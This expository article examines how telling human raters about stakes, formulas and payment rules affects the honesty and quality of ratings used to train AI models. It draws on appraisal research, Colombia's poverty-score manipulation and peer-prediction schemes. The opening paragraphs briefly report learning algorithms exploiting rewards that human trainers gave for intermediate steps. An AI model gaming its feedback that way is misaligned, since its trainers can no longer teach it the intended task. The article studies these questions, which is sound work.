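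In three later experiments with 180 people each, participants spent ten rounds training a single learner, pictured as a dog or child and controlled by one of six algorithms. Some of the algorithms treated feedback as information, while the others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People could teach the whole task to the algorithms that treated feedback as information, but generally not to the others. They didn't reduce their rewards for steps along the path when the learner exploited those rewards, and in one experiment they gave larger rewards to some of the algorithms that were best at exploiting them.

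In simulations, a teacher successfully trained all six reward-collecting algorithms by giving a large reward for reaching the house and none for the steps before it. The participants apparently needed to know something about the learner that they didn't work out from watching it. Telling them how it used rewards might have helped, though Ho and colleagues didn't test this.

In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report that people training a simulated robot used rewards to guide it as well as to give it feedback. If someone gives a reward to encourage the next action, an algorithm that applies it to the previous one will learn the wrong thing.

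Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. As people came to understand how the robot learned, they changed how they rewarded it. Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that a robot should show people what it might do next, for instance by looking at the object it would use, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to robots that learn from demonstrations, since their teachers usually can't see what the robots have already learned.

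A developer could do something similar by showing raters how the current reward model scores a few practice answers. A rater who saw the model give high scores to confident mistakes would know which errors to explain most carefully. It would be safer to show her the scores after she had judged the answers herself, because she might otherwise copy them.

The developer can also change the algorithm instead of the rater. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that treat feedback as communication and account for the trainer's teaching strategy, including what she may mean by giving no feedback. This is a better solution when people have a strong and predictable habit, as they seem to with regret. It is harder when they differ as much as the dog trainers did, especially if each rater contributes few judgments. In that case, explaining to raters how their feedback will be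 interpreted is probably easier than working out what each of them means by it.

### Does a purpose make people work harder?

Telling raters what their work is for might improve it even if they already understand the question. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) tested this with 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India who didn't know they were in an experiment. The job was to mark cells in medical images. It paid 10 cents for the first image and less for each later one, down to 2 cents.

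The researchers told one group that they were helping to identify tumor cells, and thanked them. They gave a second group no purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". They gave a third group the same description but warned them that their labels would be thrown away.

Knowing the purpose made people more likely to take part. Of those who knew it, 80.6% labeled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those given no explanation and 72.3% of those who knew their work would be discarded. The difference between the last two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

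The purpose had a larger effect on quantity. About 46% of the first group labeled five or more images, compared with 37% of the second. Knowing that the labels would be discarded didn't significantly reduce this number.

The results for quality were almost the reverse. Chandler and Kapelner measured quality as the share of cells that people marked within two pixels of the center. Telling people the purpose of the task raised that share by only 0.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, while telling them their labels would be discarded lowered it by 7.2 points.

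The researchers could measure quality only for people who stayed. They presume that those who left would have done worse work. If so, the true effect of discarding labels was larger. Giving workers a purpose may also have kept some less careful ones in the job, which would have hidden a small improvement among the rest.

AI developers would probably benefit only modestly from stating a general purpose. Most raters already know it, and others may guess it, like the worker in the second group who assumed that the "objects" were cells and found this interesting. Getting more judgments is also of limited use if the judgments aren't more careful.

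The drop in quality is more relevant to disclosing weights. Klockmann and colleagues found that people with less influence were less generous, and the drop suggests that they may also be less careful. However, the workers whose labels were discarded also knew that nobody would check their work. That may be the main reason their quality fell, because they didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the second group did. A rater with a low weight whose work is still checked might be as careful as before.

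### Would trained raters just echo the algorithm?

One objection to training raters is that their answers will then fit the algorithm's assumption only because the developer taught them that assumption. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer teaches.

A rater following the partial return rule adds up what has happened so far, but the rule doesn't specify how much a coin is worth. Someone who likes coins and someone who hates them can follow the same rule and choose different paths, so the algorithm can still learn what each values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their approach on these grounds, since they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves.

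But a rule can still prevent people from expressing something important. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. People trained in partial return must sometimes have chosen a path that they didn't think was better. If the dataset labels these choices simply as "preferences", anyone who uses it later will misunderstand them. This would be especially bad in the authority role, where a panel that had learned to ignore long-term consequences would no longer be giving the public's view.

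The objection is also right that a better fit after training isn't evidence that the model describes how people naturally choose. A developer can check this by leaving some raters untrained and comparing their answers. It can also ask raters to explain their choices. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared driving behavior and had to give a reason and a confidence rating for every choice.

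Explaining how the developer will interpret an answer is different from telling raters what to prefer. A useful test is whether two people with different values could both follow the instruction and still disagree. "Judge only the steps shown" passes this test, but NVIDIA's instruction to slightly prefer the shorter of two equally good responses fails because it gives everyone the same answer. An instruction like NVIDIA's is fine in the extension role, but not when the developer wants raters' own views.

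The training experiments crossed this line. The researchers told people that the path with the higher number was always better, and corrected them when they chose the other one. They could do this because they had set the point values themselves. A developer that wants to learn people's own values doesn't have the right answers in advance, so correcting a rater's choice may just teach her the developer's opinion.

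None of the groups received only a plain explanation of how the algorithm would interpret their choices, so we don't know how well that would work. For the software example, the explanation could be as short as "We will treat your choice as a judgment of the work done so far. If you expect problems later, describe them in the comments." The rater would then know how her choice would be interpreted, and she could use the comments to raise a concern that the algorithm would otherwise misread.

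## What do surveys and workplace ratings show about raters who know the stakes?

Managers tend to rate their employees more generously when the ratings will be used to decide raises or promotions. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1950s, so there is far more evidence on it than on AI raters, and much of that evidence comes from people doing their ordinary jobs.

*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. In each experiment, some people rated employees for an administrative purpose, such as pay or promotion, and others rated them for research or to help them develop. The administrative ratings were higher by 0.32 standard deviations on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, that difference would move an employee from the middle of the other ratings to above about 63% of them.

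The raw gap was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. Jawahar and Williams adjusted it upwards because noise in ratings makes a real difference look smaller. They also counted every study equally because three of the 22 supplied 92% of the sample. Weighting them by sample size would have given a raw gap of 0.40.

Jawahar and Williams estimated that the effect could range from −0.46 to 1.11 depending on the circumstances, so administrative ratings may even be harsher in some workplaces. The table gives the gap, in standard deviations, for different kinds of study.

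| What differed | Larger gap | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real organizations: 0.41 | Laboratories: 0.09 |
| Who gave the ratings | People working in organizations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 |
| Whom they rated | Subordinates: 0.40 | Superiors: 0.09 |
| How they saw the work | In person: 0.41 | On videotape: −0.04 |

Some of these groups are very small, with only six laboratory studies and two that used videotape. The first three differences are significant only on a one-sided test, which Jawahar and Williams could justify because they had predicted the direction. Still, it makes sense that leniency is greatest when managers judge people they work with and the ratings are, in a phrase from a 1951 study, "for keeps".

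A laboratory experiment that uses volunteers and pretend consequences might therefore miss most of the effect. A developer that tests a disclosure on volunteers and finds no change shouldn't assume its working raters would react the same way.

### Would AI raters be lenient too?

Most of a manager's reasons for leniency don't apply to someone who rates a chatbot, since the rater doesn't have to deal with it afterward. Jawahar and Williams suggest that managers inflate ratings to avoid giving bad news, to get their staff a raise, or to motivate a poor performer. Some managers lower ratings to punish a rebellious employee.

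Some raters may have to face the people they judge, though, because developers and vendors often ask experienced raters to review their colleagues' work, as in the HelpSteer2 project. A reviewer who knows that a low mark could get a colleague fired is in much the same position as the managers in the appraisal studies, so those studies are better evidence about reviewers than about raters who compare answers.

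Leniency towards the chatbot itself would also do less damage when the developer is comparing answers than when it needs an absolute score, for instance to decide whether a model is good enough to release. Suppose a rater would honestly score two answers 6 and 8 out of 10. If she adds one point to each, the second answer still wins by two. If she tries to add three, the scores become 9 and 10 because the scale stops at 10, and the gap shrinks to one. Jawahar and Williams warn that administrative ratings are probably crowded near the top of the scale in this way.

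Managers also agree with each other less when the stakes are real. When two supervisors rate the same employees, their ratings correlate on average at about 0.61 if the ratings are for research and 0.45 if they are for administrative decisions. A field study by Harris, Smith and Champagne (1995) likewise found that research ratings were more reliable. Adding the same number of points to every rating wouldn't change the correlation, so managers must be doing something less uniform, such as inflating some employees' ratings more than others' or rating everybody near the top. However, the two averages come from different sets of workplaces, which may differ in other ways.

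The evidence is less clear on whether administrative ratings are worse at identifying good employees. Jawahar and Williams describe one analysis in which job interviews predicted research ratings better than administrative ones, with average correlations of 0.47 and 0.36. In another, two intelligence tests predicted administrative ratings better, with correlations of 0.83 for administrative ratings and 0.57 for research ratings. The second analysis had only 581 people in its administrative group, and the researchers who ran it thought the result was a fluke.

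An employer could try to get honest ratings by telling raters that the ratings are for research and then using them to set pay. Jawahar and Williams call this a one-time solution at best and dishonest at worst. The same would be true of a developer that told raters their scores were only for research and then used them to decide on a release. Once the raters found out, they would have no reason to believe the developer's next statement about how it would use their scores.

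### Hiding the scoring key

An employer can also tell managers what the ratings are for but hide how it scores their answers. The US Army tried this with its officers in the 1940s.

On an ordinary rating form, the rater can see which answers are favorable. The Army's alternative was the forced-choice form, which the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes as an extreme attempt to disguise the rating scale. The manager picks the best description of an employee from several that sound equally good, and someone else calculates the score.

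Personnel Research Section's *Comparison of the Rating Check List (RCL) and Forced Choice List (FCL)* (1946) explains how the Army's psychologists built one version:

1. They measured how favorable each word or phrase sounded, and how well it predicted an officer's success.
2. They paired words that sounded about equally favorable but differed in how well they predicted success.
3. They put one flattering pair and one unflattering pair in a group, with a neutral word between them.
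4. The rating officer chose the word that described his colleague best and the word that described him least.
5. The psychologists scored his choices with a secret key.

One group contained "attentive", "easily confused", "listless", "responsible" and "sincere". An officer who wanted to help a friend could tell that "responsible" was better than "listless", but not whether it would earn more points than "attentive".

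The psychologists compared this form with an open checklist, on which officers marked how well each of the same words applied. Forced-choice scores correlated at 0.466 with an index based on ratings by the officers' associates among 111 officers, and checklist scores correlated with it at 0.345 among 123 others. The difference favors the hidden key but could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The forms were also part of a research project, so the people completing them may have had little reason to inflate the scores.

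Raters used both methods at once on a third group of officers, whose checklist scores correlated at over 0.5 with the same index. The psychologists thought the raters may have considered each word more seriously because they knew they would have to choose among the words afterwards. If so, part of the benefit came from making raters think, which doesn't require secrecy.

#### Did it stop inflation?

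Highland and Berkshire (1951) noted in *A Methodological Study of Forced-Choice Performance Rating* that researchers had published little evidence that the forced-choice method resisted inflated ratings, though this was supposed to be one of its main advantages. They reproduced a chart of scores from official ratings by Sisson, who described the new Army form in 1948. The forced-choice form produced more low scores than the conventional one, but they didn't find the difference impressive.

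The later evidence is also inconclusive. In Jawahar and Williams's analysis, the gap between administrative and research ratings was 0.18 standard deviations on forced-choice forms and 0.34 on ordinary scales. Only three studies used forced choice, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Highland and Berkshire tested six forced-choice forms on instructors at Air Force technical schools, and asked some raters to give the highest scores they could. The best forms used four statements that all sounded favorable. Forms that mixed flattering and unflattering statements, as the Army's did, were easier to inflate and less valid. The likely reason is that a secret key makes inflation harder only when the choices look equally good. A rater who wants to flatter a colleague can avoid calling him "listless" even if he can't guess the rest of the key.

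#### How officers reacted

The Army's psychologists found that people preferred the open checklist to forced choice. Highland and Berkshire suggested that officers may have resented not knowing how high or low they had rated someone, or disliked choosing which of two unflattering statements better described a fellow officer. Their third explanation was that if managers use leniency to avoid an unpleasant responsibility, a form that prevents leniency will annoy them.

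*The Subtle Art of Evaluation* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2002) reports that the Air Force used the Army's rating form when it became a separate service in 1947. Two years later it introduced its own, which had twice as many factors to rate and half a page for comments. Officers' dislike of the Army form may have contributed to the change, but a new service had other reasons to want its own. Inflated ratings became a problem again, and in 1974 the Air Force limited how many top ratings each rater could give. It abandoned the limit after complaints that units could use it to choose in advance whom to promote.

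Other solutions don't require secrecy. In *Validity of Ratings as Related to Rating Techniques and Conditions*, Bayroff, Haggerty and Rundquist (1954) studied ratings of about 400 officer students and found that averaging several ratings was the more effective way to make the ratings valid. AI developers already do something like this when they collect three to five judgments on each pair of answers.

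A developer could build a forced-choice form for chatbot answers. It could ask raters whether "gives a concrete example" or "mentions an important exception" best describes an answer, rather than which answer is better, and the developer could keep secret how many points each description earns. This would suit the evidence role, in which raters report what they see. It wouldn't suit the extension role well, because raters can't apply the designers' standard if the designers hide it from them. A public panel would have even more reason to object, since its members couldn't tell what they had voted for.

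### When Colombia released its formula

The clearest case of people exploiting a formula comes from Colombia, which in the 1990s began using a poverty score to decide who could get certain public benefits. Municipal officials sent interviewers to households, mostly in poorer neighborhoods, and a computer program turned the answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance.

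Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. There was no clear jump at the cutoff before 1998, but from then on many more people scored just below it than just above it, and the difference grew over time.

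In most records, the score matched the formula's result for the recorded answers, so people had usually changed the answers rather than typing in a lower score. To do that well, they needed to know how each answer affected the score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

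Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Ninety-seven percent of them scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a national survey. Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified.

They also ruled out some innocent explanations. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but that should have affected other surveys too, and household surveys from 1997 and 2003 showed no jump at 47. The formula also did not produce more combinations of answers just below the cutoff.

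Politics is a better explanation. The jump was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, so a few extra votes mattered more. This difference appeared only in the six months before an election. Mayors couldn't run for consecutive terms, but they could help their party or their own later careers.

The release of the formula may not have caused all of this. The government released it across the whole country, so there is no comparison group of officials who never received it. Early on, many people also thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and officials conducted more interviews around elections. People later learned that they needed a low score, which gave officials more reason to provide one at the same time as the formula probably made cheating easier.

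#### Why the cutoff matters

A small lie can have a large effect when a score is near a cutoff. Lowering a family's score from 49 to 47 could get it health insurance, while lowering a score from 60 to 58 had no effect. An official who knew the formula could see which families were close to the cutoff and which answers to change.

A single judgment in a training dataset rarely has this kind of effect, because no prize depends on reaching a particular total. But some parts of the process have cutoffs. NVIDIA discarded a pair of answers if even the three closest scores were more than two points apart. A company might also release a model only if raters mark fewer than 2% of its answers as harmful. An employee who badly wants the launch and knows the current figure is 2.1% also knows that changing a few judgments could be enough to get the model released.

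A personal stake also played a part, since families wanted insurance and politicians wanted votes. Most raters have nothing comparable to gain from a chatbot's behavior, though they do have a stake in any cutoffs that determine their pay.

The people who cheated also had access to the records of thousands of other people, as a vendor does but an individual rater doesn't. If a vendor's contract depends on a quality score and the developer discloses the exact formula, the vendor could alter answers on a scale that no rater could. Giving the formula to vendors might therefore be riskier for a developer than giving it to raters. In practice, the developer may be more willing to give it to vendors because they are its business partners.

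For its second poverty census, which began in 2003, Colombia changed the questionnaire, kept the new formula secret, and restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Secrecy didn't end the problem. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documented manipulation by individuals in the second census. People can guess without seeing the formula that a family with more children and fewer possessions will look poorer, and there were already stories during the first census of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children.

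A developer that publishes a cutoff can use Camacho and Conover's detection method. Before announcing the cutoff, the developer can record how many scores fall just above and just below it, then check whether a gap appears after the announcement. A gap won't identify the people responsible, but it will show that something has changed.

### Guessing what the asker wants

Raters may change their answers to match what they guess the developer hopes to see, even when they have nothing to gain. Experiments on demand effects suggest this is usually a small problem in surveys.

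In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told people what the researchers expected of them in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Merely stating the expectation shifted people's responses by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The shift was considerably larger when the researchers asked people outright to do them a favor by answering in a certain way.

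Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, ran five political survey experiments and told some respondents the hypothesis, but those respondents didn't shift their answers towards it. Even offering respondents money to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect.

These results are reassuring about telling raters that their choices will train a model. People in these studies changed their answers little even when given an explicit hint about which answer to choose, and "Your choice will help train a model" gives no such hint. The results also make it less likely that demand effects explain all of the changes in the ultimatum and music experiments.

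But a survey respondent loses nothing by ignoring the researcher's wishes. A rater works for the developer or its vendor, may have a reviewer checking her work, and probably wants more work next month. If the developer says it wants a less cautious model, she would be sensible to mark cautious answers down. In the extension role, the developer is paying her to do this. But if it wants to find out whether users think the model is too cautious, stating its preference tells raters which answer to give.

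The size of a demand effect therefore depends on what the developer tells raters. The developer can usually explain how it will use the ratings without saying which result it hopes for. For example, "We will use these ratings to set how often the model refuses" is much safer than "We will use these ratings to reduce refusals".

### Surveys that count

So far, higher stakes have mostly made answers worse, but economists who use surveys to measure how much people value public goods, such as cleaner rivers, worry that low stakes do the same. People who know they won't be billed can say they would pay, and they often report higher amounts than they actually pay when the payment is real.

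Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions*, argue that respondents' incentives depend on whether they think a survey is consequential, meaning that it may influence a decision they care about. Respondents who think it is have a reason to consider which answer serves them best. For those who think it isn't, every answer is equally good, and economic theory gives no reason to expect a truthful one.

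That answer isn't always honest. Suppose a city asks residents whether to clean up a river for $50 per household. The more people say yes, the more likely the city is to do the cleanup and collect the money. A resident who thinks the cleanup is worth $80 should say yes and one who thinks it is worth $20 should say no, so neither can gain by lying.

Now suppose the city asks how much each resident would pay, and residents believe their answers will affect the decision but not their bills. The resident who values the cleanup at $80 can say $1,000 to make it more likely. Answers affect the decision in both surveys, but only the first gives residents a reason to be honest. A majority vote between two answers differs from an average of scores in the same way.

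Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested the idea in a field experiment about a public good. Participants chose repeatedly between two options, and the researchers varied how directly those choices led to real payments. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully even without a binding payment, as long as they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

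The condition about influence fits the experiment by Klockmann and colleagues, in which people became more selfish when they supplied less of an AI's training data. It also poses a problem for developers, because a rater who learns that she supplies 0.02% of the data may conclude that her answers hardly matter. A developer could also truthfully tell her, for example, that only three to five people will judge each pair, so her vote may well decide how the pair enters the dataset.

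The survey results apply best to projects that ask people for their own preferences, because a respondent who values a river at $80 is the authority on that number. A rater who follows written criteria is applying someone else's standard and may not care whether the model meets it. Knowing that her ratings have consequences might make her more careful if she cares about the users, but that doesn't follow from theory.

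### Raters with no settled opinion

All of this assumes that a rater has a judgment to report or misreport, which Ghafouri and colleagues show is sometimes doubtful. Survey researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a "non-attitude". People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one rater gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello", and the chatbot had offered to help. Another rater gave both 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a different problem, in which people construct an opinion on the spot. The second rater may have found the reply balanced one time and evasive the other.

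Researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as opinions constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. Some of the inconsistency may also come from context, because PRISM's participants often scored several replies side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a different score depending on the replies shown with it.

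For the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning but different wording. In about 17% of cases, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

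The errors didn't cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Demographic, political and psychological information about the raters explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

#### What disclosure does to a weak opinion

A rater with no opinion on an answer has nothing to misreport, but she may be especially sensitive to what the developer says about how it will use her rating, because that may shape any opinion she forms on the spot.

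Suppose a rater is unsure about the Kanye West reply. Without trying to manipulate anything, she may give it 87 for being careful if she has just read that her ratings will help make the model safe for schools, or 54 for being dull if she has read that they will help make the model a better conversationalist.

This is a prediction, since Ghafouri and colleagues didn't vary what raters knew. A developer could test it by having raters score some answers twice, a few weeks apart, and telling only half of them before the second round that their scores would be used for training. The other half would show how much scores change when raters aren't told, so the developer wouldn't mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of disclosure.

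The test might also show that disclosure helps. A rater who gives "Hello" a random score may think harder if she believes the score will matter. But thinking harder won't produce a useful opinion on every greeting. A developer would do better to let raters say they have no preference, which the six-point scale for HelpSteer3-Preference didn't allow. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of survey answers changes dramatically when people can say "I don't know".

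### When consequences reward honesty

Knowing the consequences helps when a rater would be happy for the developer to act on her honest answer. The resident who votes on the river and the manager who rates an employee both fully understand the consequences. The resident wants the city to follow her real preference. The manager often doesn't want the company to act on his real opinion, because the employee would lose her raise and he would have to explain why.

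Knowing the stakes can give the same person a reason to be careful and a reason to be lenient. For example, a nurse might check whether a chatbot gives the right doses of common medicines. If she learns that her ratings will train a model that patients use, she has a good reason to be careful, since she presumably wants patients to get the right dose. If she learns that her ratings will also decide whether a colleague who wrote some of the answers keeps his job, she may overlook his smaller mistakes.

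Now suppose the company tells her that it will end the project, and her contract, once the error rate falls below 1%. She then has a reason to keep finding errors. She may not invent any, but she could become stricter about slightly rounded doses or slightly incomplete warnings. Keeping the 1% target secret would make it harder for her to know when to be strict, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because she can probably guess that the company will need her less as the chatbot improves. The company could reduce the conflict further by promising her a fixed period of work, whatever she finds.

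## Does explaining how raters are scored and paid make them more honest?

Explaining a payment rule can make raters more honest only if the rule rewards honesty. Even then, an explanation full of numbers may work less well than simply telling raters that honest answers earn them more.

Designing such a rule is hard because many ratings, such as which of two replies is friendlier, have no right answer to check. To reward good work on these questions, a developer has to compare the rater's judgments with something else, and the easiest comparison is with another rater's judgments.

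### Paying for agreement

Suppose a rater earns $1 whenever her choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She prefers answer A, which is informal, but she expects 70% of her colleagues to choose answer B, which is formal. She can expect to earn $0.70 if she chooses B but only $0.30 if she chooses A, because A has a 30% chance of a match.

A rater who doesn't know this rule will probably say A, while one who understands it has a good reason to say B, even if she doesn't care what the model learns. The rule can therefore tempt raters who would never bother to misreport to steer a model.

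Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, explain that paying raters for agreeing with each other encourages them to over-report the majority answer. It rewards honesty only if every rater thinks her own answer is also the one a colleague is most likely to give. That assumption is reasonable when one reply contains an obvious mistake, but it fails for raters who know they are in a minority. A developer that wants to know how opinion divides needs those raters' honest answers most.

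A developer can unintentionally reward raters for agreeing with each other, for instance by dropping those who keep disagreeing with the rest, as the vendor for HelpSteer2 did. Keeping such a policy secret protects the data only until raters notice who gets dropped.

### Paying more for a rarer match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a solution called peer prediction. Each rater reports what she thinks. The system uses her report to predict another rater's report, and pays her according to how accurate the prediction is. They proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by lying as long as the others are honest.

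A simpler version, the peer truth serum, still pays for agreement but divides the payment by the share of raters expected to give that answer. Suppose everyone on a project knows that raters usually prefer the informal answer 20% of the time and the formal one 80% of the time. A match on the informal answer then pays $1/0.2, or $5, and a match on the formal one pays $1/0.8, or $1.25.

The rater in the example reads a particular pair and prefers A. She takes her reaction as a sign that this informal answer is better than most, so she raises her estimate of A's share from 20% to 30%. She now earns 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 on average if she reports honestly and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 if she misreports.

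Raters who prefer B also do best by saying so. If A's share is 20% overall and the raters who prefer A expect 30%, those who prefer B must expect 17.5% for the estimates to average 20%.

| The rater's preference | Chance that a colleague says A | Expected pay for saying A | Expected pay for saying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $1.50 | $0.88 |
| B | 17.5% | $0.88 | $1.03 |

The rater who prefers A still expects to be outvoted. She only has to think that A is more popular than the raters who prefer B think it is. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues call this requirement self-prediction, and it is much weaker than expecting to be in the majority.

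#### What has to be true

All the raters also have to start from the same expected shares. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call this kind of shared starting belief unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy in their version if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. But they tested their method on language models, so their results are weak evidence of how people would respond to it.

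The other raters also have to be honest. If they all agree to click A without reading anything, each of them earns $5 on every pair, whereas honest raters average about $1.13. No rater can gain by honestly voting for B instead, because that vote would match no one. Theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium. The developer can make it less attractive by calculating the expected shares from the answers it receives. If everybody clicks A, A's share becomes 100% and a match pays only $1.

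Another rule, correlated agreement, removes the reward for always clicking A. A rater gains a point if her answer matches a colleague's answer about the same pair, and loses a point if it matches the colleague's answer about a different pair. Raters who always click A match every time on both comparisons, so they score zero. With the numbers above, honest raters match on 72% of same-pair comparisons and 68% of different-pair comparisons, for an average score of 0.04.

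The peer truth serum also gives raters very little reward for reading. A rater who always clicks the same answer earns $1 per pair on average if her colleagues are honest, about 13 cents less than if she read carefully. If reading takes her several minutes, she might decide not to read carefully once the rule has been fully explained to her.

#### Honesty pays on average, but not every rater wants the average

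Zhang, Pennock and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers a rater's expected score, while real payments often depend on passing a threshold. For example, a rater might need one $5 match to qualify for a bonus. If she is honest, she has a 6% chance of getting one on any pair, because she and her colleague must both prefer A. If she always clicks A, her chance is 20%.

A rater who is afraid of losing her job has the opposite problem. If she prefers A but needs to avoid earning nothing, her best choice is to say B, because that gives her a 70% chance of earning something instead of 30%. Under this rule, honesty is the best strategy for someone who cares only about her average pay, but these two raters care about something else.

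A simple fix is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A rater whose score is halfway between the lowest and highest possible gets a 50% chance, and a higher score gives her a better chance. Since she either wins or doesn't, anyone who wants the prize should try to make her average score as high as possible. But the lottery adds luck, so careful raters will more often earn less than careless ones. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the questions into batches and running a separate lottery for each.

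They also propose a new rule for questions with two possible answers, which fixes in advance how many of each answer a rater's file should contain. If she says A too often, the system changes some of her A's to B's at random before it scores her. This removes the reward for repeating the popular answer, and it did well in their simulations. However, a vendor would have to explain to raters why it based their pay on altered answers.

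### The Bayesian truth serum

A developer may not know the expected shares in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets them from the raters themselves. Each rater gives her own answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013), the score for an answer is:

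score = log(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n predictions. If 30% of raters choose A and the average prediction for A was 20%, then A scores ln(0.3/0.2), about 0.41. If the other 70% choose B and the average prediction for B was 80%, then B scores ln(0.7/0.8), about −0.13. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if most people gave a different answer.

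The full version adds a score for the predictions, to give raters a reason to make them carefully. This score is the sum over all answers of x × log(y/x), where x is the answer's actual share and y is the rater's prediction of that share. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

To see why raters can expect to earn more by answering honestly, suppose a rater prefers A and predicts that 30% of people will agree. She knows that people who prefer B will give a lower prediction, so she expects the average prediction to be below 30%. She therefore thinks A will probably be more common than people predicted. A rater who prefers B can reason the same way about B.

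The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs, update them using Bayes' rule, and belong to a group so large that no single answer affects the share of people giving each answer. It also doesn't rule out equilibria other than honest answering. Weaver and Prelec doubted that a real survey would satisfy these assumptions, and tested the method on people.

### What happened when people heard that honesty pays

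To catch untruthful answers, Weaver and Prelec gave people a list of brands, scientific terms, historical figures and other items, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognized. Anyone who claimed to recognize an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities answered questions about 72 items. The researchers told some of them that a scoring method would reward honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it, and that the top third of scorers would each win $25, but didn't explain the formula. They asked the comparison group to answer honestly and gave each person in it a one-in-three chance of winning $25 at random. Some people in each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

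The second experiment used 60 items and 117 students. The students were paid according to their truth serum scores on each item, and after each answer they saw what they had earned and what the other answer would have earned. The reward for claiming to recognize an item was now 25 cents. The table shows the percentage of invented items that students claimed to recognize.

| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
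|---|---|---|
| No special incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Reward for each claim | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and reward for each claim | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum reduced false claims considerably, even when people had a reason to make them. In the first experiment, people told about it also spent almost a minute longer on the questions, which suggests that some of the improvement came from people being more careful rather than more honest.

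The first experiment can't show whether the formula itself had any effect, because people saw their scores only at the end and so were responding to a promise. The second experiment is more informative. Among people who had both incentives, false claims fell by roughly 18 percentage points over the course of the survey, apparently because they learned that false claims lost them money.

In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the promise too. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. These people claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items overall, and fewer as the survey went on. So people can learn that honesty pays without being told, though the group was small and they had to lose some money first.

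#### Could the truth serum punish honest people?

The truth serum may have made people slightly too cautious. In the second experiment, recognition of the real items fell from 58% to 54%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. One of the largest drops, 19 points, was for Vicente Fox, a former president of Mexico. Some students in the comparison group may have been bluffing about him, but some in the truth serum group may have known the name and been too cautious to say so.

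People can also be honestly wrong. Of the people given only the truth serum incentive, 54% still claimed to know the invented grammar term "interjunction", probably because they were thinking of "interjection". A low score is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty on any one question.

The first experiment also shows that the truth serum depends on other people's honesty. When Weaver and Prelec calculated truth serum scores for the group that had only the reward for claims, saying yes to an invented item scored better on average than saying no, because false claims were more common than the group had predicted. If a developer introduced the truth serum on a project where raters were already misreporting, it could reward them for misreporting.

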